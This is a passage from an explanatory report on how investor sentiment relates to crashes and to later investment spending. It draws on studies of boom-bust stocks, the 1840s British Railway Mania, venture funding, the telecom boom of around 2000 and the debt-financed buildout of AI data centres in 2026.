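Every boom-bust stock crashed, because a crash is part of the definition. This selection on the outcome limits what anyone can learn from the figures above. Suppose 300 stocks have a run-up, 200 of them crash, and analysts were optimistic about 186 of those 200, or 93%. If analysts were also optimistic about 93 of the 100 that didn't crash, then 186 of the 279 stocks with optimistic forecasts crashed. That is 67%, the same as for all 300, so optimism would not have helped investors predict a crash. If analysts had been optimistic about only 60 of the survivors, 76% of the stocks with optimistic forecasts would have crashed, and the signal would have had some value.

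The definition also makes crashes look quicker than they are, because it excludes any share that took three years to halve. Klement reports that about 75% of the boom-bust stocks had halved within a year of their peak. Goetzmann (2015), in *Bubble Investing*, warns that looking only at booms that crashed makes bad outcomes seem more typical than they are. In his records of stock markets around the world since the early 20th century, a crash was only slightly more likely after a boom than at other times.

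Most of Stolborg and Greenwood's figures, including the 52% expected return, the growth forecasts and the low short interest, compare the boom-bust stocks with the average share, which had usually not doubled in price. Their press coverage figures come only from shares that crashed. Only their tests that also included run-ups without a crash can show whether a signal distinguishes the run-ups that crashed from those that didn't.

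In the wider sample, the chance of a 50% crash was 75% when growth forecasts were one standard deviation higher, up from 67%. Crashes were also more common when expected returns and borrowing fees were higher, but short interest had almost no predictive value. Stolborg and Greenwood conclude in their abstract, reprinted in Capital Spectator's *Research Review* (2025), that "the most bullish forecasts predict the highest crash risk".

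Bullish forecasts raise the odds of losing half the investment from about 2 to 1 to 3 to 1, a factor of about 1.5. That is a real improvement in prediction, but an investor who would sell at a 75% chance of such a loss would probably also sell at 67%. The 67% figure is high partly because shares that double in six months tend to be volatile, and volatile shares often halve without any mania. A fair base rate would come from equally volatile shares that hadn't had a run-up. The 5,306 episodes are also far from independent, since many belong to the same few booms.

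These results cover individual companies and may not hold for a whole industry. One overexcited analyst may be behind the extreme forecasts for a small software company, but extreme forecasts for all AI companies would require analysts to share a mistake or to be right that AI will be extremely profitable.

### Whether talk of a bubble is a warning

Several investors have concluded that open worry about an AI bubble is a good sign. Cathie Wood, who runs the fund company ARK, said in November 2025 that it reassured her because she thought people had worried much less during the technology and telecoms bubble. Powell similarly argued that November had probably been a safer time than mid-January 2026, because American searches for "AI bubble" peaked in early November and fell to a small fraction of that by mid-January, while AI share prices stayed high.

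Lamont thinks this is backwards. He points out that in 1929 the *New York Times* reported a warning about a "speculative mania" in April and a stormy Senate debate on speculation in June, a few months before the September peak. He also cites James Mackintosh of *The Wall Street Journal*, who counted journalists' uses of the word "bubble" and found that they rose steadily through the late 1990s, to almost 6,000 in 1999. Lamont concludes that people who have to ask whether they are in a bubble are probably in one, or close to it. When he wrote in early 2026, he didn't think AI shares had reached that point.

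The two kinds of evidence can both be accurate because they measure different things. An article about Yahoo in 1999 would usually have covered its results or a new service, while an article about the stock market was more likely to discuss whether prices were too high. Readers could therefore find thousands of mentions of a general market bubble but very few in the coverage of any one company. Similarly, an analyst who counts bubble articles about Nvidia may get a different answer from one who counts articles about an AI bubble, even if both use the same newspaper and dates.

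Wood's memory of the dot-com years doesn't fit Lamont's evidence. Powell's argument has a gap, because Stolborg and Greenwood showed that crashes were more common when analysts' forecasts were bullish, but not that run-ups with little bubble talk crashed more often than those with a lot. The press said little about most of the shares that crashed, but it may have said just as little about those that didn't.

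Lamont also selected his evidence on the outcome, choosing headlines from years he already knew had ended badly. He acknowledges that he has not done a rigorous analysis over time. In Acadian's *Are we in a bubble?*, he suggests a panel of economists to consult, many of whom have correctly called markets overvalued, but notes that he hasn't formally checked their record. Mackintosh's count shows another weakness of bubble talk as a signal. If mentions rose steadily, a rule that warned at each new record would have warned for several years before the crash. The count also kept rising after the crash began and peaked in 2002, so many of the mentions were about a bubble that had already burst.

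Investors may also keep buying despite talk of a bubble. *Speculating on Higher Order Beliefs* uses more than twenty years of Robert Shiller's surveys, in which American investors reported what they thought other investors believed. The answers suggest that many investors are willing to buy shares they consider overvalued because they expect others to become even more optimistic.

Judging Lamont's claim also requires counting the warnings in ordinary years. Marco Grotteria, Afonso Monteiro and Constantine Yannelis did this for 170 years of *The Economist*. Wilkins (2026), in *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment*, reports that they used a language model to go through about 796,000 articles and score the roughly 468,000 that discussed financial markets in any depth. Roush (2026), in *Business journalists and bubbles*, relays from the *Financial Times* that the articles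 implied, on average, a 20% chance of a major market collapse within six months. At that rate there would have been a collapse every two and a half years, but there was about one every ten. The implied chance never fell below 12%, and there were bubble warnings in every month of the record.

Bubble talk alone is therefore no evidence of a bubble, which counts against Lamont's rule of thumb in its simple form. But Grotteria and colleagues also found that a bubble was much more likely when warnings rose well above their usual level. Their index put the probability of a bubble at 94% before the dot-com crash and at 97% for AI in September 2026. This supports a weaker version of Lamont's view, but not the idea that heavy bubble talk is reassuring.

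The index's past success may be exaggerated, because a language model trained on recent text has learned how 1929 and 2000 ended. It may therefore score articles from those years as more alarming than readers found them at the time. Grotteria and Othen (2026), in *New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to expect major market collapse*, advise business leaders to prepare for a crash, but the 97% is only the chance that a bubble exists. Whether the dot-com reading was useful depends on when the index first got that high. A reading of 94% in 1997 would have been about as early as Greenspan's speech, and anyone who sold then would have missed most of the boom.

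## Railway shares and railway building in 1840s Britain

The evidence so far concerns share prices, but the Railway Mania, a British boom of the 1840s, also shows what happened to construction when enthusiasm faded. Private investors paid for almost all the building, Parliament had to approve each line, and historians have estimated the companies' annual spending.

### Deposits and calls

A railway company needed an Act of Parliament, because only an Act could force landowners to sell their land. Campbell and Turner (2012), in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, describe the process:

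1. Promoters published a prospectus, usually in the newspapers, and invited people to apply for shares.
2. Successful applicants paid a deposit of about 10% and received a certificate, which they could sell.
3. By the end of November, the promoters sent Parliament their plans and a contract in which investors undertook to provide three-quarters of the capital.
4. Parliament considered the scheme in its next session.
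5. If the Act passed, the company began building, usually about a year later, and demanded the rest of the money in instalments over several years.

People referred to these instalments as calls. Someone might pay £2 at first for a £20 share. If fully paid shares in that railway rose to £22, the part-paid share would be worth about £4, so a 10% rise in the railway's value would double the buyer's money. Campbell (2010), in *Bubbles and Leverage*, found that on their first day of trading, new railway shares beat the market by an average of 76% in 1844 and 107% in 1845. Baker and Wurgler count first-day gains as a sign of enthusiasm, but these gains also reflected the small deposits. If investors had paid the full price at the start, their returns would have been fairly modest.

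Small deposits also let promoters launch many more railways than investors had yet paid for. When share prices peaked, almost 200 new railways were listed on the stock market, but shareholders had paid in enough to build fewer than 20 of them.

### Prices turned two years before spending

In Campbell and Turner's daily index, railway shares peaked at 1,984 on 8 August 1845. They fell to 1,623 by the end of November and reached a low of 673 in April 1850, 66% below the peak. An older index, which covers a few established lines, fell by 64%, from 167.9 in July 1845 to 60.5 in October 1849.

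The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko collected figures on construction in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010). Parliament approved 91 miles of new line in 1843, 805 in 1844 and 2,700 in 1845. It approved the most, 4,538 miles, in 1846, after prices had turned. Approvals then fell to 1,354 miles in 1847, 371 in 1848 and just 8 in 1850. Spending took longer to fall:

| Year | Spending on railways | Share of national income | New miles opened | Miles in service |
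|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | £4.8 million | 1.0% | 105 | 2,044 |
| 1844 | £5.0 million | 1.0% | 104 | 2,148 |
| 1845 | £13.1 million | 2.4% | 293 | 2,441 |
| 1846 | £30.0 million | 5.2% | 595 | 3,036 |
| 1847 | £43.9 million | 7.3% | 909 | 3,945 |
| 1848 | £33.1 million | 5.7% | 1,400 | 5,345 |
| 1849 | £24.8 million | 4.2% | 687 | 6,032 |
| 1850 | £13.1 million | 2.5% | 589 | 6,621 |

Railway spending peaked in 1847, and the middle of that year came 23 months after the peak in share prices. Because the spending figures are annual, the true lag could be anywhere from about 17 to 28 months. Estimates by the historian B. R. Mitchell, which Campbell cites, give slightly different shares of national income (5.7%, 6.7% and 4.7% for 1846 to 1848) but also peak in 1847. Odlyzko notes that the railways then employed about twice as many construction labourers as the British Army had men.

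Spending on railway building more than tripled in the two years after share prices fell in autumn 1845, and it did not fall back to its 1845 level until 1850. The price fall was therefore a poor predictor of an immediate investment bust. A smaller railway boom in the 1830s had a similar lag. Promoters launched most of those lines in 1836 and 1837, and spending peaked in 1839.

### Why building went on

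Parliament's timetable explains part of the delay. Promoters had to submit their plans by 30 November 1845. When share prices fell that autumn, promoters had already hired engineers and collected deposits, so their schemes still reached Parliament in 1846.

Shareholders were also legally obliged to pay calls. If a payment was two months late, the company could sue for the money with interest, or begin taking the shares to sell them. Some investors still defaulted, and Campbell found that missed payments were significantly more common when a call was larger than the share would be worth after paying it. But many others had to find the money. Railway share prices fell substantially in weeks when companies made calls, so the building programme was pushing prices down.

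Finishing a half-built line often made sense even when the whole project had been a mistake. Suppose a company has spent £600,000 on a line that will cost £1 million and earn £30,000 a year. The return is only 3% on the whole cost, but because an unfinished line earns nothing, it is 7.5% on the £400,000 still to be spent. Odlyzko gives this as the reason spending stayed high in 1850, when few shareholders were still enthusiastic. The same reasoning could apply to a half-built data centre.

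Many investors also thought the price fall was temporary. In *This time is different* (2010), Odlyzko describes how the 1830s railway boom eventually made money for investors, although it had looked like a failure while the lines were being built. Shareholders in the 1840s could reasonably blame low prices on the calls and expect a recovery once the trains were running. They were also encouraged by dividends, which stayed high for about 18 months after prices began to fall.

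During the financial crisis of 1847, railway companies struggled to raise capital. One contemporary report estimated that they would otherwise have spent about £64 million that year, rather than £44 million. In October 1848, several leading railways announced that they would drop much of their planned construction. Parliament had approved 9,768 miles between 1844 and 1848, but the network grew by only about 5,300 miles between 1843 and 1852, so nearly half of the approved mileage was still unbuilt.

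### The mood of the press

Campbell, Turner and Walker (2012), in *The Role of the Media in a Bubble*, tested whether the tone of the press predicted railway share prices. They used software to count positive words in the editorials of the *Railway Times*, the most widely read railway paper, and in *The Economist*. They also read the articles from October 1843 to October 1847 and scored each column as positive, neutral or negative, scoring reports of past events separately from forecasts.

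Neither the positive words nor the forecasts in the *Railway Times* helped predict share returns over the next four weeks. If positive words had no effect, a link at least this strong would appear by chance 57% of the time. There was much clearer evidence that the newspaper's tone improved after prices rose. The software's positivity score averaged 11.6% both in 1845, when shares peaked, and in 1850, when they hit their low.

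Advertising was a better guide to construction. Advertising in the *Railway Times*, mostly for new railways, grew from about 7,000 words a week in 1843 to 45,000 in 1845. Applications to Parliament rose from 63 to 562 over the same period. The advertising surged in the autumn of 1845, too late to warn of the price fall but well before the peak in spending. It may also help explain the fall. Campbell and colleagues suggest that investors saw that so many new lines would compete with the existing ones and reduce their dividends, just as a poor harvest was threatening the economy.

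*The Economist* criticised railway speculation on 5 April 1845, four months before the peak, and *The Times* did so on 1 July. Many people at the time credited *The Times* with ending the boom, and the *Railway Times* attacked it in nine lead articles in a row. But railway shares rose by 0.38% on average in the week after either paper published an editorial on railways. That average covers eight years and includes editorials on other railway matters, so it could hide a strong reaction to one warning. However, the editorials of October 1845 mostly repeated arguments made months earlier.

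### Who invested

A large number of novice investors is one of Goldfarb and Kirsch's conditions for a bubble, but historians disagree about how many there were in the Railway Mania. Odlyzko writes that most investors were new to share markets. Campbell and Turner reached a different conclusion from Parliament's printed lists of subscribers to 765 schemes. Women and clergymen provided 1.2% of the capital, and merchants 30.7%. The top 1% of investors provided 31.3%. In Scotland, at least 30.6% of subscribers also owned bank shares, so they had invested before.

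These lists are good evidence of who first financed the railways, but they leave out anyone who bought shares from the original subscribers. The list for the peak year also omits everyone who subscribed less than £2,000. The records of one established company, the Great Western Railway, include later buyers. These records suggest that women and inexperienced investors were more likely than merchants to buy high and sell low.

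### Traffic forecasts and the sceptics

Odlyzko argues that investors could have foreseen their losses from published figures. British railways took in about £6 million in 1845. Odlyzko infers from the size of the planned network that investors needed railways to take in about £60 million a year by the early 1850s. Nobody then had reliable figures for national income, but newspaper readers knew that the government collected a little under £60 million a year in taxes. Investors were in effect expecting the public to spend about as much on railways as it paid in national taxes. Actual railway revenue in 1852 was £15 million.

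Companies also had forecasts for individual lines. Specialists known as traffic takers estimated a line's revenue from the existing traffic on roads and canals, a method that had worked very well in the 1830s. Their forecasts for the new lines implied a profit of about 7% of capital, compared with 10–15% for the lines of the 1830s. Investors thought this was too cautious, but it was too optimistic. Odlyzko reports that costs were about 50% higher than expected, revenue was 30–40% lower, and running expenses took half the revenue instead of 40%. This is what those errors would do to a typical line, taking the revenue shortfall as 35%:

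| Per mile of line | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Construction cost | £20,000 | £30,000 |
| Yearly revenue | £2,333 | £1,517 |
| Yearly profit after running expenses | £1,400 | £758 |
| Return on capital | 7% | 2.5% |

The best-known sceptics, including *The Times*, James Wilson of *The Economist* and the wealthy MP James Morrison, worried that railways would absorb too much of the country's capital, but they expected most sound lines to be profitable once they opened. In November 1845, Wilson advised shareholders in established railways to keep their shares. The sceptics' calls for government limits may have made promoters hurry to submit schemes before the rules changed. Sceptics generally thought the country could afford £20–30 million of railway spending a year, and actual spending averaged £33 million from 1846 to 1849, so they were much closer on spending than on profits.

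Dionysius Lardner, a science writer, did publish the stronger argument in October 1846. He showed that the industry as a whole would earn little and correctly expected new lines to cost about £30,000 a mile. Investors ignored him, although most of the money was still unspent.

### Were investors irrational?

Odlyzko thinks investors suffered from a "collective hallucination", because simple arithmetic would have shown that the planned railways could not pay. Campbell argues that dividends, growth and risk can explain railway share prices, and that a bubble did not cause their rise and fall. In *Bubbles and Leverage*, he also found that the new railways were not overpriced compared with a sample of other companies.

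One rational explanation Campbell doesn't accept is that shares in a new technology fall when the whole economy comes to depend on it, because investors can no longer avoid its risks by also owning other shares. Campbell and Turner (2010) tested this on their daily index in *‘The Greatest Bubble in History’* and found little evidence for it.

Campbell and Odlyzko disagree partly because Campbell asks whether railway shares were priced sensibly compared with other shares, while Odlyzko asks whether the whole planned network could make enough money. Railway shares could pass Campbell's test even if the industry was building too much. Average dividends fell from 7% in 1847 to 3% in 1850, so investors may have judged the next year or two well but later years badly.

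Odlyzko's argument is strongest from the middle of 1846, when the scale of the approved lines was clear. He concedes that the case was less conclusive in mid-1845, when prices peaked. His £60 million figure is also an inference from the combined plans, and no individual investor had to believe it. Someone who bought shares in one line may have expected many of the other lines to fail, as many did.

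### What a reader of the mood could have known in 1845

By the summer of 1845, the first-day gains and the large number of prospectuses showed that enthusiasm was extreme, and *The Economist* had already warned against speculation. But a reader could not have used these signs to predict that prices would peak in August rather than a year earlier or later. The railway press's optimism was no help either, because it followed prices.

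Spending was much easier to predict, because Parliament had already approved 3,505 miles of line in 1844 and 1845. At the engineers' estimate of £20,000 a mile, those lines would cost about £70 million. Spread over the expected three to five years, that was £14–23 million a year, or roughly three to five times what the railways had spent in 1844. A forecast based on these approvals would have been too low, because costs overran and Parliament approved even more lines in 1846. But it would have correctly predicted a surge in construction, whatever happened to share prices, and would have been more accurate than a forecast based on investor sentiment.

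Enthusiasts were also right that Britain would want a much bigger railway network, though building it took far longer than they hoped. The network had tripled to 7,336 miles by 1852 and reached about 24,000 miles in the early 1920s. Most of the original shareholders did not benefit. The novelist Charlotte Brontë owned shares issued at £50 that had once reached £120 but were worth £20 by late 1849.

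This outcome has led some people to see the Mania as a good way to get railways built. Harford (2025), in *Are bubbles good, actually?*, put that view to Odlyzko and the historians William Quinn and John Turner, and found them less enthusiastic. Odlyzko (2016) calls the competitive process that produced the network wasteful, but thinks central planning in the 1840s would probably have done worse.

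Pessimism after the crash was also a poor predictor of the technology's future. In 1855, *The Economist* called the railways "great failures" commercially, although their revenue had already risen from £12.7 million in 1850 to £20.5 million. It reached £26.4 million in 1860.

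## How investor mood reaches venture funding, credit and company spending

British railway shareholders had signed contracts requiring them to keep paying, which is one reason construction continued after investor mood soured. New technologies now get money mainly from venture capital, companies' own budgets and loans, which respond to investor mood at different speeds.

### Venture capital

Venture capitalists invest money from pension funds, universities and wealthy families, and profit when their start-ups go public or a larger company buys them. Listed share prices therefore affect what a start-up is worth to them. Suppose a fund expects a start-up's yearly sales to reach $100 million in five years and wants to make ten times its money. If investors value similar listed companies at five times their sales, the start-up should be worth $500 million by then, and the fund can justify valuing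 it at $50 million now. If listed companies rise to 15 times sales, the fund can justify $150 million for the same start-up.

*Venture Capital Investment Cycles* (Gompers, Kovner and colleagues, 2005) tested how American venture firms responded to stock market signals between 1975 and 1998. When an industry's shares did well, the firms with the most experience in that industry increased their investment in it the most. Newer firms and firms with experience in other industries reacted less. The extra investments were not significantly less successful than the rest, so Gompers and colleagues concluded that the firms were responding sensibly to good opportunities. If they are right, a surge in venture funding partly reflects good opportunities as well as excitement. But their data end in 1998 and so exclude the century's biggest venture boom, which began soon after.

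In the dot-com boom, American venture funding rose from about $21 billion in 1998 to $54 billion in 1999 and $105 billion in 2000. It then fell to about $41 billion in 2001 and $20 billion in 2003. The Nasdaq peaked in March 2000, yet venture firms still invested more than $20 billion in every quarter of that year. Their investment dropped to about $13 billion in the first quarter of 2001. Venture firms had already raised the money they were investing in 2000, and they can take months to negotiate a deal. This delay of six to twelve months was much shorter than the roughly two years that the railways took.

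Mood also affects what kind of company gets funded. *Investment cycles and startup innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) compared American start-ups first funded in hot markets with those first funded in quieter ones. The hot-market start-ups were more likely to go bankrupt, but those that went public were worth more on their first day of trading and had more patents, which other inventors cited more often. Rhodes-Kropf told MIT Sloan that investors in hot times fund everything they would have funded anyway and add more radical projects.

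Markets may get hot because radical ideas have appeared, rather than hot markets leading investors to fund such ideas. To separate the two explanations, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf looked for changes in the supply of money that had nothing to do with start-ups. Pension funds often set one budget for all private investments, so when they put more into buyout funds, which buy mature companies, venture funds tend to receive more too. Start-ups first funded after such increases showed the same pattern, which is fairly good evidence that plentiful money shifts investment towards riskier ideas.

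A company working on a radical idea usually needs several rounds of funding, and its first investors face the risk that nobody will fund the later ones. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf call this financing risk. Suppose a start-up needs $5 million to test an idea and another $20 million if the test works. If the test has a 20% chance of working, funding the company in stages costs $9 million on average (5 + 0.2 × 20). Investors who fear that money will be scarce later could provide all $25 million at the start, but then the company may spend it even if the test fails. Many investors will choose a safer company instead. Fear of a future funding shortage can therefore reduce funding for experimental start-ups before any shortage occurs.

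Fortune (2026) reported in June that AI accounted for 87% of venture funding. If investors halved their AI funding and kept their other funding the same, total venture funding would fall by about 43%. Research on hot markets suggests that many of the AI start-ups now receiving money will fail even if the technology does well, so a wave of bankruptcies would be weak evidence that AI had disappointed.

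### Finance chiefs and company budgets

Most AI spending comes from large companies, whose managers don't need investors' approval for each project. *Expectations and Investment* (Nicola Gennaioli, Yueran Ma and Andrei Shleifer, 2016) uses a quarterly Duke University survey that asks American finance chiefs how much they expect their companies' earnings to grow over the next twelve months. The answers helped explain both the companies' investment plans and their later spending, even after the researchers accounted for share valuations and the returns investors demanded.

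The finance chiefs tended to expect too much after good results and too little after bad ones. A company's recent profits therefore affect its spending both by providing cash and by making managers more hopeful. Surveys of finance chiefs probably predict investment better than surveys of investors, because finance chiefs set the budgets. But these surveys give only about a year's notice, and a finance chief who has just seen good profits can't know that they are about to end.

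Salman Arif and Charles Lee (2014), in *Aggregate Investment and Investor Sentiment*, added up investment from American companies' accounts and found that it peaked when investor sentiment was high. Lower share returns, disappointing earnings and weaker economic growth followed. The pattern held in most of the developed countries they examined, and it remained after they controlled for share valuations and other sentiment measures. They suggest using total corporate investment as a measure of sentiment.

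The hundreds of billions of dollars that careful companies are putting into AI are hard to treat as reassurance that demand is real, because Arif and Lee's results suggest that companies as a group invest most when they are too optimistic. But their measure covers whole economies over several decades, and it doesn't show which industry has overbuilt or when managers will change their minds.

### Telecom networks around 2000

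Credit helped fund company spending in the telecom boom of the late 1990s. After a 1996 law opened American local telephone markets to competition, dozens of new carriers borrowed money to lay fibre-optic cable. The table compares approximate spending by American telecom companies, rounded to the nearest $5 billion because estimates differ, with the Nasdaq Composite.

| Year | Nasdaq at the end of the year | Telecom network spending |
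|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 2,193 | $75 billion |
| 1999 | 4,069 | $95 billion |
| 2000 | 2,471 | $120 billion |
| 2001 | 1,950 | $110 billion |
| 2002 | 1,336 | $70 billion |
| 2003 | 2,003 | $55 billion |

Telecom carriers spent more in 2001 than in 1999, although the Nasdaq had fallen by half. Many were still spending money they had raised before the crash. Spending then dropped by more than a third in 2002 and kept falling in 2003, when share prices were already recovering. Treating the 2000 fall in share prices as a warning of an investment bust would have been correct, and would have left a year or more to prepare. The same rule would have given a false alarm in 1998, when the Nasdaq fell about 30% between July and October and telecom spending then rose for two years.

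Carriers built networks for traffic that didn't come. Telecom executives often repeated that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. Andrew Odlyzko, then at AT&T's research laboratory, found that it was roughly doubling each year. After three years, traffic would be almost 2,000 times its original level at the first rate and eight times at the second. Traffic measurements could have settled which rate was right, but a survey of mood could not.

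Equipment makers hid the problem for a while by lending their customers the money to buy equipment. Lucent, the largest American maker, had committed about $8 billion to such loans by 2000. The resulting sales looked like demand, though Lucent was partly paying for them. When customers such as Winstar went bankrupt in 2001, Lucent lost future sales as well as the loans.

### Lenders' mood

Unlike shareholders, who can make many times their original investment if a company grows, lenders get back at most their money plus interest. Their enthusiasm therefore shows in how little extra interest they accept and how weak a borrower they will lend to. The usual measure of that extra interest is the credit spread, the difference between the interest rate on a company's bonds and the rate on government bonds of the same length. If a company pays 6.5% when the government pays 4.5%, its spread is two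 percentage points.

Robin Greenwood and Samuel Hanson (2013), in *Issuer Quality and Corporate Bond Returns*, measured investor mood by the quality of corporate borrowers. One of their measures is the share of new corporate bonds, by value, that come from companies with "junk" ratings, meaning a substantial risk of default. In American data going back to the 1920s, corporate bonds did poorly compared with government bonds in the years after the junk share was high. At times their expected return was lower than that of government bonds, even though they were riskier. Borrower quality also predicted poor returns more reliably than total credit growth did.

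David López-Salido, Jeremy Stein and Egon Zakrajšek (2017), in *Credit-Market Sentiment and the Business Cycle*, extended this to the real economy, using American data from 1929 to 2015. They worked in two steps:

1. Use the junk share and the level of spreads in one year to forecast how much spreads will change two years later.
2. Test whether the forecast change helps explain economic growth in that later year and the one after.

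When lenders accepted low spreads and lent to weak companies, spreads tended to widen about two years later, and the economy slowed at around the same time. Companies also raised less debt and more equity, as you would expect if lenders had pulled back. If companies had simply wanted less money, they should have raised less of both.

López-Salido and colleagues ran a similar test on measures that predict share returns and found that they were poor predictors of later economic activity. On this evidence, credit mood predicts spending better than share mood does, and with a useful lead time. However, the evidence covers the whole economy of a single country with fourteen recessions, and nobody has shown that credit mood predicts one industry's capital spending.

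The strongest signal combines debt growth with asset prices. Greenwood, Hanson, Shleifer and Sørensen (2022), in *Predictable Financial Crises*, studied crises in 42 countries since 1950. They marked a country as being in a danger zone when, over the previous three years, its growth in debt relative to the economy was in the top fifth of all cases and its growth in asset prices was in the top third. They paired business debt with share prices, and household debt with house prices. A country in either zone had about a 40% chance of a financial crisis starting within the next three years, compared with about 7% when neither debt nor prices were growing fast.

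That jump is about as large as the one from 14% to 53% after an industry's share price doubles, and the event is much more damaging. Still, six in ten warnings were false alarms over the three years. An AI investment bust can also happen without a banking crisis. Telecom spending halved after 2000 while American banks stayed reasonably healthy.

By the usual figures, the United States now meets the share-price condition but not the credit condition. Share prices have risen steeply. *美联储重磅报告* (Fan, 2026), a Chinese account of the Federal Reserve's November report on financial stability, notes that American business debt has been gradually falling as a share of GDP, although it is still high by historical standards. However, much of the borrowing for AI doesn't appear in the usual figures.

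### How companies pay for AI data centres in 2026

The hyperscalers paid for the early part of the boom mostly out of profits. The Bank of England still described the funding that way in a December 2025 report, according to The Edge Singapore, but it expected outside money, largely debt, to pay for about half of the $5 trillion of AI spending over the following five years. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees made a similar forecast in *Financing the AI boom*, published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own. They thought the risks to the financial system were moderate but said the boom could last only if AI companies met high earnings expectations.

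Amazon's free cash flow was minus $42.4 billion over the twelve months to September 2026. Its capex plan for 2026 is $220 billion, according to *当科技巨头成为“影子银行”* (Xu, 2026). If it spent around $200 billion over those twelve months, cash from its own business covered about four-fifths, and the rest had to come from borrowing or savings. The company is now arranging up to $80 billion of financing secured on the hardware it buys. The rating agency S&P expects capex at the six largest American cloud companies to reach $1.3 trillion in 2027, nearly three times the 2025 figure.

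Ordinary bonds fund a growing part of AI spending. Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank of England's estimate that hyperscalers will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025. Third-quarter capex at the four largest hyperscalers annualizes to about $840 billion. The bonds would equal roughly a third of that, though the two figures may not cover the same companies.

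Estimates of AI's share of the bond market vary widely because analysts count different things. The Bank of England puts hyperscalers at 8% of all bonds from companies with investment-grade (safer) credit ratings. Fan cites a Federal Reserve figure of about 31%, up from less than 6% in 2023, which includes a wider group of AI-related borrowers and leaves banks and other financial companies out of the total. Fortune put the share at nearly half in June. Following one series over time is a better way to track credit enthusiasm than comparing different series.

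The least visible part is off-balance-sheet debt, meaning borrowing that doesn't appear as debt in the hyperscaler's accounts. BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* describes the usual arrangement, which works roughly like this:

1. A hyperscaler and several investment firms set up a separate company to own a data centre. The hyperscaler usually takes a minority stake.
2. The new company borrows most of the money, often from private credit funds, which lend directly to companies without going through a bank.
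3. The hyperscaler signs a long lease or promises to buy the computing capacity. It may also guarantee part of the data centre's value.
4. The new company uses the hyperscaler's payments to repay its lenders.

The investment firm Blue Owl Capital, for example, took 80% of the joint venture behind Meta's $27 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana, an arrangement that kept the full debt out of Meta's accounts (Lichtenberg, 2026, *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*). Under American rules, a company doesn't record a lease as a liability until it starts using the building or the chips.

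The European Central Bank estimated in November that eight companies, including the main hyperscalers, Nvidia and Anthropic, had more than $4 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments. The Federal Reserve counted more than $3 trillion at seven companies, and Lichtenberg's *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (2026) notes that these commitments have grown faster than the companies' debt. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) puts the recorded debt of seven technology companies at just over $800 billion. The Bank of England's estimate is also more than $4 trillion, but it includes ordinary debt.

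These totals include lease payments spread over many years and guarantees that cost nothing unless the asset loses value, so the companies don't owe $4 trillion today. But the totals exceed a tenth of annual US GDP, and business debt figures leave most of them out. The credit half of the danger-zone calculation would look much less reassuring if it counted even part of them as borrowing.

Puga and five ECB colleagues (2026) also describe circular deals, which resemble Lucent's loans, in *The debt financing of AI and its implications for financial stability*. Chip makers finance cloud companies and AI developers that then buy or rent their chips, so some of the demand depends on the seller's own money. For example, Nvidia guarantees the future value of equipment in several data-centre projects and will make up the difference if that value falls too far. Boris Vujčić, the ECB's vice-president,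 wrote in the foreword to its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that circular financing makes underlying demand hard to judge. These deals also make hype measures that compare AI investment with AI revenue less reliable, because they raise both.

Lenders have begun to distinguish between AI borrowers. The BIS found that the cost of insuring hyperscalers' debt rose most for those with weaker credit ratings. ECB president Christine Lagarde (2026) wrote to two members of the European Parliament that heavy bond issuance had raised the hyperscalers' borrowing costs in dollars and euros but had only small, temporary effects on similar companies. On 30 October S&P changed its outlook on Meta's rating from stable to negative because of the company's capital spending. Meanwhile, spreads on American corporate bonds in general were still below their long-run median.

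The AI boom looks mixed on Greenwood and Hanson's ratings-based measure. Companies with strong ratings have issued most of the debt, but Xu reports that AI infrastructure made up 20% of new junk bonds in 2026, up from 5% in 2025. Some weak borrowers also look strong because a hyperscaler or Nvidia has promised to support them. Alphabet, for instance, backs some of the lease payments of Fluidstack, a young company that rents computing capacity from the data-centre operator TeraWulf. The measure may therefore miss a decline in borrower quality, because lenders are relying on the same few strong companies.

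### Why debt makes spending more sensitive to mood

Take a data centre that costs $10 billion and earns $900 million a year after running costs. To keep the example simple, ignore wear and the repayment of loans. An owner who pays for all of it earns 9% a year. An owner who puts in $2 billion and borrows $8 billion does much better when lenders are cheerful, and the advantage disappears when they become nervous:

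| Interest rate | Yearly interest on $8 billion | Left for the owner | Return on the owner's $2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5% | $520 million | $380 million | 19% |
| 9% | $720 million | $180 million | 9% |
| 11% | $880 million | $20 million | 1% |

A borrower who wants a return of at least 15% will cancel the project if interest rises from 6.5% to 9%, even though its customers and earnings haven't changed. An owner who pays in cash can still go ahead.

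Lenders also limit how much they will lend, usually in proportion to a company's earnings. Suppose a company has $100 billion of cash flow and lenders will lend it half that amount, so it invests $150 billion. Then cash flow falls 10% to $90 billion, and worried lenders will lend only a quarter of that. The company can now invest $112.5 billion, which is 25% less. If it had invested only its own cash, it would have cut spending by 10%. More than half of the 25% cut came from the lenders' change of mood.

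Debt also has to be repaid, unlike money raised by selling shares. A data-centre company with a five-year loan has to find a new lender in year five, whatever the mood is then. Insurance Journal (2026) quotes the BIS's warning that banks supporting off-balance-sheet vehicles could face trouble if a vehicle can't refinance, if private credit funds lend less in bad times, or if lenders call on the guarantees. The ECB describes a slower process, in which disappointing earnings would lead hyperscalers to recognise this debt on their own balance sheets, hurting their credit ratings and making new borrowing more expensive.

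In the short run, though, the same contracts sustain spending when mood falls. A hyperscaler that has signed a fifteen-year lease has to pay whether or not its managers still believe in AI, much as railway shareholders had to pay their calls. A builder that already has its loan will normally finish. So a slump in mood should reduce new projects first and completed capacity only later. A bust would probably show up in contract signings and new loans before it showed up in quarterly capex.

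Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, thinks today's debt is safer than the debt behind earlier crises because pension funds, insurers and sovereign wealth funds are supplying much of the money (Slok, 2026). Unlike bank depositors, these investors can't suddenly ask for it back, and research has found that insurers tend to steady asset prices in downturns. He argues that a pension fund with obligations due in twenty years is a good match for a data centre that will last twenty years.

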